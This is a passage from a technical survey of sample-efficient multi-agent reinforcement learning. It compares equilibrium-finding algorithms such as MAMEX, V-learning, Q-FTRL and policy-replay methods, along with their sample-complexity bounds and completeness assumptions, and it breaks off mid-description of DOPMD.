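In a general-sum game, unlike a zero-sum one, equilibria can have different values and each player has its own value function, so there is no single optimal Q-function for a learner to be optimistic about. The learner can instead be optimistic about policies, by estimating the highest value each joint policy might have for each player and then looking for an equilibrium under those estimates.

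### One algorithm for three kinds of equilibrium

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm called MAMEX. It treats the Markov game as a one-step game in which each player i picks an entire policy from a set Πᵢ, such as all its deterministic Markov policies, and receives payoff Vᵢ(π) under the joint policy π. An NE or CCE of the one-step game is then an NE or CCE of the Markov game, provided players can deviate only to policies in these sets. The CE differs slightly from the one defined in the first section because a player sees its whole recommended policy at the start instead of one action at a time.

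The learner does not know the payoffs, so before each episode MAMEX assigns optimistic ones:

V̄ᵢ(π) = max over f in Fᵢ of [ V_f(π) − η·L(f, π) ].

Here V_f(π) is the value that f predicts for π, and L(f, π) measures how badly f fits the past episodes. For a class of Q-functions, L is a corrected squared loss like the exploiter algorithm's, with targets computed under π. For a class of models, it is the negative log-likelihood of the observed transitions. MAMEX penalizes functions that fit badly instead of discarding them as the exploiter algorithm does, so its optimization problem has no constraints.

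An equilibrium oracle then returns πₖ, which is an NE, CCE or CE of the large game with payoffs V̄ᵢ. MAMEX draws one joint policy from πₖ, plays it for an episode and adds the data to its dataset.

For a class of Q-functions, optimism works as follows. The true Q-function of any policy π has a penalty close to zero, so V̄ᵢ(π) is at least Vᵢ(π), up to a small error. If player i deviates from πₖ to some π′ᵢ, then

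Vᵢ(π′ᵢ × πₖ,₋ᵢ) ≤ V̄ᵢ(π′ᵢ × πₖ,₋ᵢ) ≤ V̄ᵢ(πₖ).

The first inequality follows from optimism, and the second holds because πₖ is an equilibrium for the payoffs V̄ᵢ. Player i therefore gains at most V̄ᵢ(πₖ) − Vᵢ(πₖ) by deviating, which is the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the value of the policy it is about to play. The same argument applies to the CE if π′ᵢ is replaced by a strategy modification.

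It remains to bound how often the algorithm can overrate a policy by much. For this purpose, Xiong and colleagues define the multi-agent decoupling coefficient. It is the smallest d ≥ 1 such that, for every player, every μ > 0, and every sequence of functions fₖ and policies πₖ from the chosen sets,

Σₖ [ V_fₖ(πₖ) − V(πₖ) ] ≤ (1/μ)·Σₖ Σ_{j<k} ℓⱼ(fₖ, πₖ) + μ·d + 6dH.

The left side is the total error on new episodes. The term ℓⱼ(fₖ, πₖ) is the error of fₖ on the kind of data that episode j produced. For Q-functions this is the expected squared Bellman error, and for models it is a squared distance between predicted and true transition distributions. If every fₖ has a total error of at most β on the episodes before it, the double sum is at most Kβ. The best choice of μ then gives a bound of 2√(dβK) + 6dH, which has the same form as the bound from the Bellman-Eluder dimension.

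The two measures are closely related. Xiong and colleagues show that d is at most of order H·log K times a multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension, which takes into account the Bellman errors for every policy in the chosen sets. A class of Q-functions must also be realizable and complete for every such policy. With a total reward of at most 1, the players' gains from deviating, summed over all m players and K episodes, are then of order

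m·(H·Υ + d)·√K, where Υ = log(N·|Π|/δ).

N is the covering number of the largest player's function class, and |Π| is the number of joint policies in the large game. |Π| appears because the algorithm must evaluate each policy, and it isn't needed for a class of models. Dividing by K gives about m²(HΥ + d)²/ε² episodes for an equilibrium gap of ε. To return a Nash equilibrium, the learner must pick one of the πₖ at random and keep it, because a mixture of product policies is generally correlated.

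For zero-sum linear games with rewards of up to 1 per step, MAMEX has regret of order (d + d_π)·H³·√K, where d is now the number of features and d_π the number of policy parameters. The algorithm by Xie and colleagues in the previous section has regret of order d^(3/2)·H²·√K. The regret of MAMEX grows more slowly with d but faster with H. Its dependence on d matches a lower bound if d_π is no larger than d.

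These figures exclude computing time. With 10 states, 5 steps and 2 actions, a single player has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. The algorithm needs a payoff for every combination of the players' policies. Xiong and colleagues suggest approximating the payoffs and the equilibrium with standard methods, but their theorem assumes that the oracle solves the large game.

### Low-rank games with unknown features

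A year earlier, *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* gave guarantees for all three equilibria in a narrower family of games. In a low-rank game the transition probabilities factor as

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φₕ(s, a)·wₕ(s′),

where φₕ and wₕ are vectors of length d. In the linear games of the previous section the learner knows φ. Here it knows only a class M of candidate pairs (φ, w), which may consist of neural networks.

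The algorithm works in rounds. For every step h, it follows its latest policy up to step h and then draws a joint action uniformly at random. It fits φ and w to all the data by maximum likelihood, adds a bonus to the rewards in directions of φ with little data, and asks an equilibrium oracle for an NE, CCE or CE of the fitted game. In the end it returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap. The number of rounds it needs is about

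H⁶·d⁴·J²·log²|M|/ε²,

where J = A₁ × … × Aₘ is the number of joint actions.

The factor J² comes from this way of exploring. A uniform draw selects any particular joint action once in J attempts on average, so the learner needs more samples as J grows, even if d is small. A second version needs only a class of features φ and applies to block games, where each observed state belongs to one of Z hidden states. Its bound contains J³ instead of J², and d can also grow with J because the standard feature vector for a block game has length Z·J.

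The paper also tests the second version with neural networks on randomly generated two-player zero-sum block games with three actions per player. With ten steps, an opponent trained against the final policy gained an average of 0.078, 0.007 and 0.006 in the three environments. Against a standard deep-learning baseline, it gained 0.273, 0.034 and 0.032. The results varied a lot between runs. Two players with three actions each have only nine joint actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about games with more players.

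### Where the number of players enters

Ten players with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, but only 50 individual actions between them. The factor J² in the low-rank bound, where J is the number of joint actions, is then about 10¹⁴. This exponential growth of sample complexity with the number of players is called the curse of multiagency.

For MAMEX, the exponential dependence on the number of players comes from the function class. Suppose ten players have five actions each, and the class of Q-functions must represent every possible game, with each entry rounded to one of ten levels. For one state and one step, the class contains 10^9,765,625 functions per player, so log|F| is about 22.5 million. If the class assigned a value only to each individual action, log|F| would be about 115 for all ten players together. The number of policies does not cause the exponential dependence.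 With S states and H steps, there are 5^(10·S·H) deterministic joint policies, and the logarithm of that number is only about 16·S·H.

A joint class can avoid exponential growth in the number of samples if the game has enough structure. If each player's Q-function is a sum of ten terms, each depending on one player's action, then 50 weights per state describe it exactly. With d linear features, the MAMEX bound is polynomial in d and in the number of players if the policies also have few parameters. But someone has to know a suitable structure in advance, and the class must still be complete.

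The low-rank paper considers a structure that might hold in road traffic, where a vehicle's surroundings depend at first only on the vehicles nearby. Each player has a local state, and its next local state depends on its own action and on the local states of at most L players in its neighbourhood. Distant players can still affect one another over several steps. The sample complexity becomes

m⁴·H⁶·d^(2(L+1)²)·A^(2(L+1))/ε²,

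where A is the largest number of actions of any player. For ten players with five actions and L = 2, the action factor falls from about 10¹⁴ to 15,625. However, the exponent of d rises from 4 to 18, so the bound is useful only for very small d.

### Plug-in estimation in tabular games

If the states fit in a table, the simplest method is plug-in estimation. The learner queries a simulator N times for every state, step and joint action, and uses the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities of an estimated game. It then computes an equilibrium of that game. Chen and colleagues state that N of order H³/ε² is enough for both NE and CCE, up to logarithms, when ε is at most √H. There are S·H·J combinations to query, so the total is

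H⁴·S·J/ε² transitions.

For learning from episodes, Liu and colleagues (2021) obtained a bound of H⁴·S²·J/ε² episodes for all three equilibria, with the same dependence on J.

For a single agent, sampling all actions equally is close to optimal. With several players it wastes data, because the players will hardly ever choose most joint actions. To decide how to act, player i needs only its marginal Q-function, not the value of each joint action. The marginal Q-function is the player's expected return for each of its own actions, averaged over what the others do, so it has only Aᵢ entries per state. But this average changes whenever the others change their policies, so the player needs a learning method that tolerates a changing environment.

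### How no-regret learning produces an equilibrium

Adversarial bandit algorithms provide such a way. In each round, the algorithm picks one of A actions and sees only that action's reward. Its regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of that of the best fixed action. Over T rounds, the regret is at most about √(AT), even if the rewards change arbitrarily between rounds.

Suppose m players repeatedly play a one-step game, each running such an algorithm. Let σ be the joint policy that picks one of the T rounds at random and uses every player's policy from that round. If player i commits to a fixed action instead, its expected gain is its regret divided by T, or about √(Aᵢ/T). So σ is a CCE to within ε once T is about A/ε², where A is the largest action count of any player. The bound depends on the largest count rather than the sum because all players learn from the same rounds.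 The number of players enters only through a logarithm, which makes the bound hold for all players at once.

For a CE, the players need a small swap regret, which compares the learner with the best rule of the form "whenever I chose a, play b instead". Jin and colleagues use an algorithm whose swap regret is √A times the ordinary regret, so the number of rounds grows by a factor of A.

### V-learning

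Markov games add a complication, because the return from an action at step h includes the value of the next state, which changes while the players are still learning. Jin and colleagues' V-learning handles this with one number per state and step, an estimate Vₕ(s) of the player's value. Each player also keeps a count of visits and a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. All values start at their maximum, H + 1 − h. On the t-th visit to state s at step h, each player does the following:

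1. It draws an action from the current policy of its bandit algorithm for (s, h), and observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its estimate towards the new observation: Vₕ(s) ← (1 − αₜ)·Vₕ(s) + αₜ·(r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ). If the result exceeds H + 1 − h, it uses H + 1 − h as the value.
3. It reports the loss (H − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′))/H to the bandit algorithm, which updates the policy for (s, h).

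The bonus βₜ, of order √(H³Aᵢ/t), keeps the estimates optimistic. The learning rate αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) gives most of the weight to roughly the last t/H visits, because earlier visits relied on older estimates of the next state's value. A player never needs to see the others' actions or rewards. Each player's table of V has only H·S entries, compared with H·S·J for a table of Q-values.

As in the one-step game, the guarantee applies to a mixture of past policies, and the players' final policies need not form an equilibrium. The mixture must now also be consistent across steps. The output policy first draws an episode number k at random. On reaching a state s at step h, it samples one of the visits to s at that step before episode k, using the same weights as the value update, and sets k to the episode of that visit. All players then act using their policies for s at step h from that episode,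 and the procedure repeats at the next step with the new k.

For example, suppose k is 800 and the state has had 300 earlier visits. The policy might pick visit 290, which took place in episode 770. The players then use their policies from episode 770, and at the next step they consider only visits before that episode, so k can only fall. This matches how the estimates were computed, since the update of Vₕ(s) in episode 770 used the next state's value at that time, which summarized still earlier visits.

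The players share a random seed at the start of each episode so that they make the same choices. The resulting policy is correlated, and it is not Markov because k depends on the states already visited. Storing it takes about H·S·K·(A₁ + … + Aₘ) numbers, whereas an arbitrary correlated policy would need a probability for every joint action.

V-learning finds an ε-approximate CCE within about

H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes,

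and a CE within H⁵·S·A²/ε². Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently obtained the same bound for CCE and one larger by a factor of H for CE. For ten players with five actions, 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 1, the formula for CCE gives 50 million episodes. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives about 10¹⁵. Both leave out constants and logarithms.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can run the output procedure with separate seeds to get an approximate NE. The best bound for these games from a method that estimates joint actions is H³·S·A₁·A₂/ε² episodes. If both players have A actions, V-learning's bound is smaller only when A exceeds H².

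### Q-FTRL and the lower bounds

Jin and colleagues' lower bound of H³·S·A/ε² episodes is a factor of H² below the upper bound for CCE. They attribute one factor of H to the learning rate and suggest that a finer regret bound might remove the other. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) removes both, but its algorithm, Q-FTRL, needs a simulator.

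With a simulator, the learner can start at the last step and finish learning each step before it moves to the one before. The values of the next state are then fixed while the players learn. At step h, the algorithm runs K rounds. In each round, player i does the following for every state s and each of its own actions aᵢ:

1. It draws the other players' actions from their current policies and queries the simulator once, which returns a next state s′.
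2. It uses r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) as a sample of its marginal Q-function at (s, aᵢ), and averages it with earlier samples to update its estimate Qᵢ(s, aᵢ).
3. It sets its next policy at s by exponential weights, so that the probability of aᵢ is proportional to exp(η·Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)).

After K rounds, the algorithm averages the samples under the policies used and adds a bonus based on their variance. This gives the value estimate V̂ₕ that step h − 1 uses. The output at step h is a weighted mixture of the K joint policies. This mixture depends only on the current state and step, so Q-FTRL returns a Markov CCE. V-learning cannot work backward from the last step in this way, because it learns by playing episodes and cannot choose to start there.

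Each round uses S·(A₁ + … + Aₘ) queries, and about H³/ε² rounds suffice at each of the H steps. The total is

H⁴·S·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² transitions.

The sum appears because the players don't share queries. A query made for player 1 tests one of player 1's actions, and player 2 doesn't use the result. In V-learning, all players learn from every episode. V-learning's CCE bound is H⁶·S·A/ε² transitions. If all players have the same number of actions, Q-FTRL's bound is smaller when there are fewer than H² players.

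When the number of players is fixed, Li and colleagues' bound matches, up to logarithms, the lower bound of H⁴·S·A/ε² transitions in Chen and colleagues' 2026 monograph, which holds for both NE and CCE. Together, the two bounds settle, up to logarithms, how many samples are needed to find an NE in two-player zero-sum tabular games with a simulator. With m players, the bounds can still differ by up to a factor of m, because the upper bound depends on the sum of the action counts and the lower bound depends on the largest one. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is tight, since V-learning's bound already depends only on the largest count, though it has more factors of H.

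| Method | Data | Equilibrium | Bound | Action factor for ten players with five actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimation | Transitions from a simulator | NE, CCE | H⁴·S·J/ε² | 9,765,625 |
| V-learning | Episodes | CCE | H⁵·S·A/ε² | 5 |
| V-learning | Episodes | CE | H⁵·S·A²/ε² | 25 |
| Q-FTRL | Transitions from a simulator | CCE | H⁴·S·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² | 50 |
| Lower bound | Transitions from a simulator | NE, CCE | H⁴·S·A/ε² | 5 |

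Extra information about the other players can help in some games, but it has not yet improved these rates. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games in which a player's reward depends on its own action and on a total of the others' actions, such as electricity demand. Each player knows its own reward function and observes the total, so after every step it can calculate the immediate reward that each of its actions would have earned, whereas ordinary V-learning learns only about the action taken. The player still has to estimate how its actions affect the next state using only the action it took.

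Their algorithm also uses past totals to predict the next rewards, and it waits longer between value updates when the totals fluctuate. It needs about H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes for a CCE and H⁵·S·A²/ε² for a CE, the same as V-learning five years earlier. When its predictions are accurate, it has a tighter bound on the players' possible gains during learning. In simulations of an electricity grid, players had less to gain by deviating from its learned policies than from those of earlier V-learning variants.

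### Why Nash equilibria remain expensive

No-regret learning produces a mixture of joint policies, and the players need a shared signal to carry it out, which an NE does not allow. In two-player zero-sum games, each player can follow its own part of the mixture, by the argument in the previous section. In other games this can fail. Suppose two players earn 2 and 1 if both choose X, 1 and 2 if both choose Y, and nothing otherwise. If both follow the same fair coin, choosing X on heads and Y on tails, they play a CE and earn 1.5 each on average. If each player instead flips its own coin, the average falls to 0.75. The first player could then earn 1 by always choosing X, so the independent flips are not an NE.

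In general, no other method can avoid needing a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players m. Song and colleagues cite a lower bound, due to Rubinstein (2016) and earlier work, of exp(Ω(m)) payoff queries for finding an approximate NE. This holds even for one-step games in which each player has two actions and every query returns the exact payoffs. Because the bound counts queries rather than computation, unlimited computing power would not help. A later section covers the separate difficulty of computing an NE when the game is known.

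The lower bound is consistent with the MAMEX guarantee for NE, which is polynomial in the number of players when the class has few features. The bound applies to games with arbitrary payoffs, and log|F| is exponentially large for a class that contains all of them.

Markov potential games are an important exception. Such a game has a single function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential. When one player alone changes its policy, its value and Φ change by the same amount. The simplest examples are games in which all players receive the same reward, where Φ is the shared value.

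Song and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-CA, uses the potential to reduce the problem to single-agent learning. It holds the other players' policies fixed and learns an approximate best response for each player in turn, which takes about H³·S·Aᵢ/ε² episodes for player i. If some player can gain more than about ε, that player switches to its best response, and the algorithm starts again. Each switch raises Φ by about ε. If Φ can vary by at most Φ_max, there can be only about Φ_max/ε switches before no player has much to gain. Multiplying the two numbers gives

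Φ_max·H³·S·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε³ episodes.

Since Φ_max is at most H·m, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of players. For ten players with five actions each, the factor m·(A₁ + … + Aₘ) is 500. However, the number of samples grows as 1/ε³ instead of the usual 1/ε², although an earlier method by Leonardos and colleagues (2021) needed 1/ε⁶.

### Why these methods need a table

Neither V-learning nor Q-FTRL can work when there are too many states to list, because V-learning's bandit algorithms improve only when a state recurs and Q-FTRL queries every state in every round.

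Replacing the table of V with a function class is difficult. *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* noted in 2022 that no known algorithm learned efficiently while approximating only V, even for a single agent. A state value doesn't show which action to take, and V-learning leaves that choice to the bandit algorithm at each state. Work since 2023 has therefore approximated the marginal Q-functions, with a separate function class for each player.

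## A separate function class for each player

Under independent function approximation, player i has its own class Fᵢ of candidates f(s, aᵢ) for its marginal Q-function. No candidate takes the other players' actions as input, so log|Fᵢ| need not grow with the number of players. In early 2023, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du) independently showed that a learner can use such classes to find equilibria from a number of samples polynomial in the number of players. Practitioners were already using the idea in independent PPO, a deep-learning method in which each agent learns values of its own actions only. Cui and colleagues call its good experimental results surprising because those values do not account for changes in the other agents' policies.

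### Why V-learning does not carry over

A marginal Q-function changes whenever another player changes its policy. In the coordination game at the end of the previous section, the first player earns 2 if both players choose X. Its marginal value for X is 1.8 if the other player chooses X with probability 0.9, and 0.2 if that probability falls to 0.1. Data collected before the change therefore describe a different function.

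V-learning handles this in the tabular case because each value estimate averages over earlier visits to the same state, and the players can carry out the corresponding policy by sampling from those visits. With regression, the estimate at a state also draws on data from other states, which the players collected while following other policies. The players then cannot use a list of visits to identify the policy that has the estimated value. Wang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to extend V-learning's incremental updates to general function classes.

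Both papers instead use policy replay. The learner stores its past policies and discards the data. For each new estimate, it follows the old policies to reach a variety of states and collects fresh data there, with the other players using the policies being evaluated. Each regression then has a fixed target.

### V-Learning with Policy Replay

Wang and colleagues' basic algorithm is V-Learning with Policy Replay (VLPR). It starts from a policy π¹ that chooses actions uniformly at random. Iteration t then produces πᵗ⁺¹ as follows:

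1. Form the replay mixture, which picks one of π¹, …, πᵗ at random and follows it.
2. Set the value after the last step to zero, and work backwards from step H to step 1.
3. At step h, run the first subroutine, which finds an approximate CCE for that step alone. In each of t rounds, the players follow the replay mixture up to step h and then try out their current policies for that step. Player i records r + V̄ᵢ,ₕ₊₁(s′), where V̄ᵢ,ₕ₊₁ is its value estimate for the next step, and passes the result to a no-regret algorithm. The average of the t joint policies becomes the new policy for step h.
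4. Still at step h, run the second subroutine, which estimates the value of this new policy. The players collect another t rounds of data with the policy held fixed. Each player fits a function in its class and adds a bonus, which gives V̄ᵢ,ₕ.

At the end, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random. That policy is Markov, unlike the output of V-learning.

The guarantee depends on a bonus Gᵢ,ₕ(s) that bounds the error at each state and shrinks as the replay mixture covers the state better. The first subroutine must ensure that no player can gain more than G by changing its action at step h, if the rest of the episode is worth V̄ₕ₊₁. The second must return a V̄ₕ(s) that exceeds the expected sum of the reward and V̄ₕ₊₁ by between G and 2G, unless it reaches the maximum possible value. Both conditions must hold at every state, because a deviating player may visit states that the joint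 policy rarely reaches.

By induction from the last step, V̄ᵢ,₁(s₁) is at least what player i could earn with a best response. It also exceeds the value of the policy itself by at most twice the sum of the expected bonuses. The equilibrium gap of πᵗ is therefore at most

2·Σₕ E[ Gₕ(sₕ) under πᵗ ], for the player with the largest sum.

A third condition limits how long the bonuses can stay large by requiring that the expected bonuses at any step add up to at most about √(LT) over T iterations, where L measures the problem's complexity. The average gap is then of order H·√(L/T), so T ≈ H²L/ε² iterations are enough to reduce it to about ε.

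Iteration t needs about t rounds at each of H steps. If each round takes Γ episodes, the total over all iterations is about H·Γ·T², or

H⁵·L²·Γ/ε⁴ episodes.

### Retraining only when the data have doubled

The rate 1/ε⁴ arises because VLPR retrains from scratch in every iteration, even though the replay mixture hardly changes between iterations. In most iterations, the accelerated version, AVLPR, just plays its current policy for one episode and records the states. It retrains only when a summary of the recorded states has grown by a constant factor since the last retraining. In the tabular case, the summary is the number of visits to a state. For linear features, it is the determinant of a matrix that sums φφᵀ over the recorded states, so it grows when the players reach new directions in feature space.

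Suppose a single count triggered the retraining and T were one million. Retraining in every iteration would take 1 + 2 + 3 + …, or about 500 billion rounds per step. Retraining at iterations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would take about one million. In general there are many counts or directions to track, and the number of retrainings is at most D·log T for some constant D. The total becomes

H³·L·Γ·D/ε² episodes.

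The players can run VLPR without communicating, as long as they share a source of random numbers. In AVLPR, a player must also tell the others when its summary triggers a retraining.

### Linear marginal functions

AVLPR needs subroutines that meet the conditions. Wang and colleagues construct them for tables and for linear classes, in which player i knows a vector φᵢ(s, aᵢ) of d features. They assume a form of completeness for linear argmax policies, which choose the action with the highest φᵢ(s, aᵢ)·w for some weight vector w. If all players follow such policies, one backward step applied to any function with values between 0 and H must give a function linear in φᵢ. The condition covers nonlinear functions because V̄ includes a bonus that is not linear in the features.

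This assumption makes the no-regret step difficult. The algorithm needs low regret at every state, but its policies must stay within mixtures of linear argmax policies, because otherwise the other players' marginal Q-functions may not be linear. Running a separate bandit algorithm at each state would break the second requirement, and standard algorithms for linear bandits with changing contexts control regret only on average over states. Wang and colleagues use Expected Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. Each player adds up its past weight estimates, adds a random vector, and takes the action that has the highest estimated value under the resulting weights. One weight vector determines the action at all states, so the policy has the required form. The regret bound holds at each state and does not depend on the number of states.

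To collect data for player i, the algorithm has that player choose uniformly at step h while the others follow their current policies. A round therefore takes Γ = m episodes. With L = d³A⁵H² and D = d·m·H, the bound for an ε-approximate CCE is

d⁴·H⁶·m²·A⁵/ε² episodes,

where A is again the largest number of actions of any player. For ten players with five actions, m²A⁵ is 312,500, compared with about 10¹⁴ for the squared number of joint actions in the low-rank bound of the previous section. The factor A⁵ comes largely from the uniform choices, which rarely test any particular action when there are many of them.

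Cui and colleagues avoid powers of A with an algorithm called PReFI. Between updates of the policies, it collects a whole batch of fresh episodes and estimates the marginal Q-function for all actions at once. Each player can then use a no-regret algorithm for full information, such as exponential weights, which sees an estimated value for every action instead of only the one it took. The data come from policies the learner has already produced, so no uniform choice is necessary. However, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² updates with 1/ε² episodes each, and the bound is

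d⁴·H¹⁰·m⁴/ε⁴ episodes,

with only a logarithmic dependence on A. A CE costs another factor of A. If the marginal Q-functions are only approximately linear, with error ν, the equilibrium gap is at most ε + 4ν, and the algorithm doesn't need to know ν.

Which bound is smaller depends on the number of actions. With ten players, ten steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), the PReFI bound is smaller when each player has at least 16 actions. With ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to 40 actions. These comparisons ignore constants and logarithms, and the two bounds also rely on different assumptions.

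### Potential games and the tabular case

Neither algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in general. For Markov potential games, Cui and colleagues extend the best-response method of the previous section to linear features. Their single-agent solver finds each approximate best response in about H⁶d⁴/ε² episodes. The learner computes one for all m players before each of the roughly H·m/ε switches, so it needs

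m²·H⁷·d⁴/ε³ episodes

for an approximate Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

Features can reduce the number of samples needed in congestion games, where each player chooses a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route. A player's reward is the sum of the rewards from its facilities, and each facility's reward depends on how many players use it. With 20 roads, a player can have up to about a million sets to choose from, but 20 features describe its marginal Q-function exactly because the expected reward of a route is a sum over its roads. For F facilities, the method needs about m²F²/ε³ samples, compared with m¹²F⁶/ε⁶ for the earlier decentralized algorithm. A centralized algorithm from 2022 has a better bound, m²F/ε².

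Policy replay also improved the bounds for small games. For a Markov CCE, the only earlier algorithm that avoided exponential growth in the number of players was by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022). Cui and colleagues give its bound as H¹¹·S³·A/ε³ episodes, while Wang and colleagues give H¹⁰ in place of H¹¹. Both 2023 papers reduce it to

H⁶·S²·A/ε² episodes.

With a table, the players can run ordinary bandit algorithms at each state, so they don't need PReFI's batches. They retrain when the visits to some state have roughly doubled. For 100 states, 10 steps, five actions and ε = 1, the formula falls from 5·10¹⁷ to 5·10¹⁰. V-learning's formula gives 5·10⁷, so requiring a Markov policy still raises the known bounds by a factor of H·S. Cui and colleagues also obtain the first such guarantee for a Markov CE, with A² in place of A.

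### Later refinements

The linear results of 2023 had either a slow rate in ε or a high power of A. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) avoids both. AVLPR requires a bonus that bounds the possible gain at each state and does not depend on the random data of the current run. Proving such a bound for a learner that doesn't choose actions uniformly would solve an open problem about linear bandits with changing contexts and rewards. The paper instead allows the bound to be random, as long as it holds with high probability and is small on average.

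A random bound can sometimes be very large, so the algorithm repeats the no-regret subroutine about log(1/δ) times and at each state keeps the run with the smallest total bound. By Markov's inequality, a single run exceeds twice its expected total with probability at most 1/2, so ten runs all do so with probability below 0.1%. At any one state, all players must keep the same run, because each player's guarantee assumes the policies that the others used in it. The learner also gives different bonuses to different actions, which lets it tolerate large estimation errors for actions it seldom takes. The resulting bound is

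m⁴·d⁵·H⁶·log S/ε² episodes.

The logarithm of S is manageable even for large finite games. Go has at most 3³⁶¹ board positions, and the logarithm of that number is about 397. But the bound gives no guarantee for infinite state spaces. With ten players, 20 features and 10³⁰ states, the bound is smaller than AVLPR's only if each player has at least 11 actions.

Fan and colleagues get better dependence on m and d by using a simulator with local access. Each player keeps a core set of state-action pairs whose features cover the directions seen so far, and the no-regret algorithm samples only at these pairs. If a query leads to a state with an uncovered direction, the player adds pairs from that state to its core set, and learning restarts. Because the features have only d dimensions, learning restarts at most about m·d·H times.

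Before returning a policy, the algorithm plays it to check that it stays among covered states. It also learns an approximate best response for each player and plays that against the others' policies. Without this second check, a deviating player might reach states where the value estimates are unreliable. The algorithm needs

m²·d³·H⁶·min{log S/d, A}/ε² queries.

If (log S)/d and A are both larger than 1/ε², the guarantee changes to m²·d⁵·H¹⁴/ε⁶. For ε = 0.1 and d = 20, this condition requires more than 100 actions and log S above 2,000.

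| Result | Data | Equilibrium | Bound | Completeness needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Episodes | CCE | d⁴·H⁶·m²·A⁵/ε² | Linear argmax policies |
| Cui and colleagues | Episodes | CCE | d⁴·H¹⁰·m⁴/ε⁴ | Policies the algorithm produces, approximately |
| Cui and colleagues, potential games | Episodes | NE | d⁴·H⁷·m²/ε³ | Policies the algorithm produces, approximately |
| Dai and colleagues | Episodes | CCE | d⁵·H⁶·m⁴·log S/ε² | Policies the algorithm may produce |
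| Fan and colleagues | Queries at visited states | CCE | d³·H⁶·m²·min{log S/d, A}/ε² | A restricted policy class, approximately |

Bounds counted in episodes must be multiplied by H to be comparable with Fan and colleagues' bounds, which count queries. With a full generative model, Fan and colleagues reduce the bound to d·H⁵·m·log S/ε² when log S/d is the smallest of the terms that limit it. A lower bound of d·H⁴/ε² follows from the tabular one, because a table is a linear class with d = S·A features. This is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about m·H·log S. All these rates date from 2023 and 2024, and later work may have improved them.

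### Completeness for all policies makes the game nearly tabular

The main weakness of these results is in the last column of the table. A player's marginal Q-function depends on the other players' policies, so completeness has to hold for a whole set of those policies. Wang and colleagues prove that almost no game with many states would satisfy the simpler requirement that completeness hold for every Markov policy.

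Suppose completeness held for every policy. Fix a step h, a player i and a possible next state s′. For any policy π of the other players, there is then a weight vector θ(π) with

P(s′ | s, aᵢ, π) = φᵢ(s, aᵢ)·θ(π) for all s and aᵢ.

To find it, apply completeness to the next-step function that is 1 at s′ and 0 elsewhere, then to the function that is 0 everywhere, and subtract the two weight vectors. The rewards cancel. The rest of the argument is linear algebra:

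1. Take a state s⋆ where the others' actions can affect what happens next. Choose s′, an action aᵢ, and two policies π and π′ of the others that differ only at s⋆ and give s′ different probabilities there.
2. Let v = θ(π) − θ(π′). At every state other than s⋆ the two policies agree, so the features of all of player i's actions there have a product of zero with v.
3. At s⋆, φᵢ(s⋆, aᵢ)·v is not zero. So φᵢ(s⋆, aᵢ) cannot be a linear combination of the feature vectors at other states.
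4. Every state like s⋆ supplies one such vector, and these vectors are linearly independent. In d dimensions there can be at most d of them.

If any player's action affects the transition at a state, that state counts as an s⋆ for at least one other player, so with m players there are at most d·m such states at each step. For ten players with 20 features each, the limit is 200, even if the game has 10³⁰ states. At every other state, the players' actions do not affect the next state. Wang and colleagues call such a game "essentially tabular" because a learner can ignore these other states when it learns the dynamics.

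The paper's proof concerns transitions, but the same steps show that player i's reward can depend on the other players' actions in only a few states. In the remaining states, a player's action affects only that player's immediate reward, so there is no strategic problem to solve.

Restricting the policies blocks the first step of the proof, because a linear argmax policy uses one weight vector for all states, and changing it to alter the action at s⋆ will usually alter actions at other states too. But the restricted assumption can still require player 1 to have at least as many features as there are states. Suppose the state at the last step is a number x from 1 to 1,000, and two features are enough for player 2 to follow any rule of the form "take the first action if x is at least t". If that action adds 1 to player 1's reward, player 1's features must represent a function that jumps from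 0 to 1 at t, for every threshold t. These 1,000 functions are linearly independent, so player 1 needs at least 1,000 features.

Cui and colleagues require approximate linearity only for the policies that their algorithm evaluates, but nobody knows these policies in advance, and they depend on the no-regret method. With exponential weights, a policy involves a sum of many truncated linear functions plus bonuses, and Wang and colleagues point out that this is more complicated than a linear argmax policy. Neither assumption obviously implies the other.

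The examples that Cui and colleagues give are also fairly simple. They cover tabular games, single-agent problems with linear transitions, congestion games with one state, and games whose states fall into a small number of known groups, where states in the same group behave almost identically. In the last case the algorithm treats all states in a group alike, so its policies stay within the restricted set. None of the examples has both several players and a large state space that can't be reduced to a small one.

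### General classes and a weaker equilibrium

VLPR applies in principle to nonlinear classes, but someone has to find subroutines that satisfy its conditions, and Wang and colleagues do so only for linear classes and tables. For other classes they offer Decentralized Optimistic Policy Mirror Descent (DOPMD). Each player has a class Fᵢ of marginal Q-functions and also a finite class Πᵢ of Markov policies, and keeps a probability distribution Λᵢ over Πᵢ. In each round:

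1. Every player draws a policy from its distribution.
2. The players take turns to explore. While player i explores, the others keep to the policies they drew, so player i faces a fixed single-agent problem. It repeatedly plays the policy whose value is most uncertain, measured by the difference between the highest and lowest values consistent with the data.
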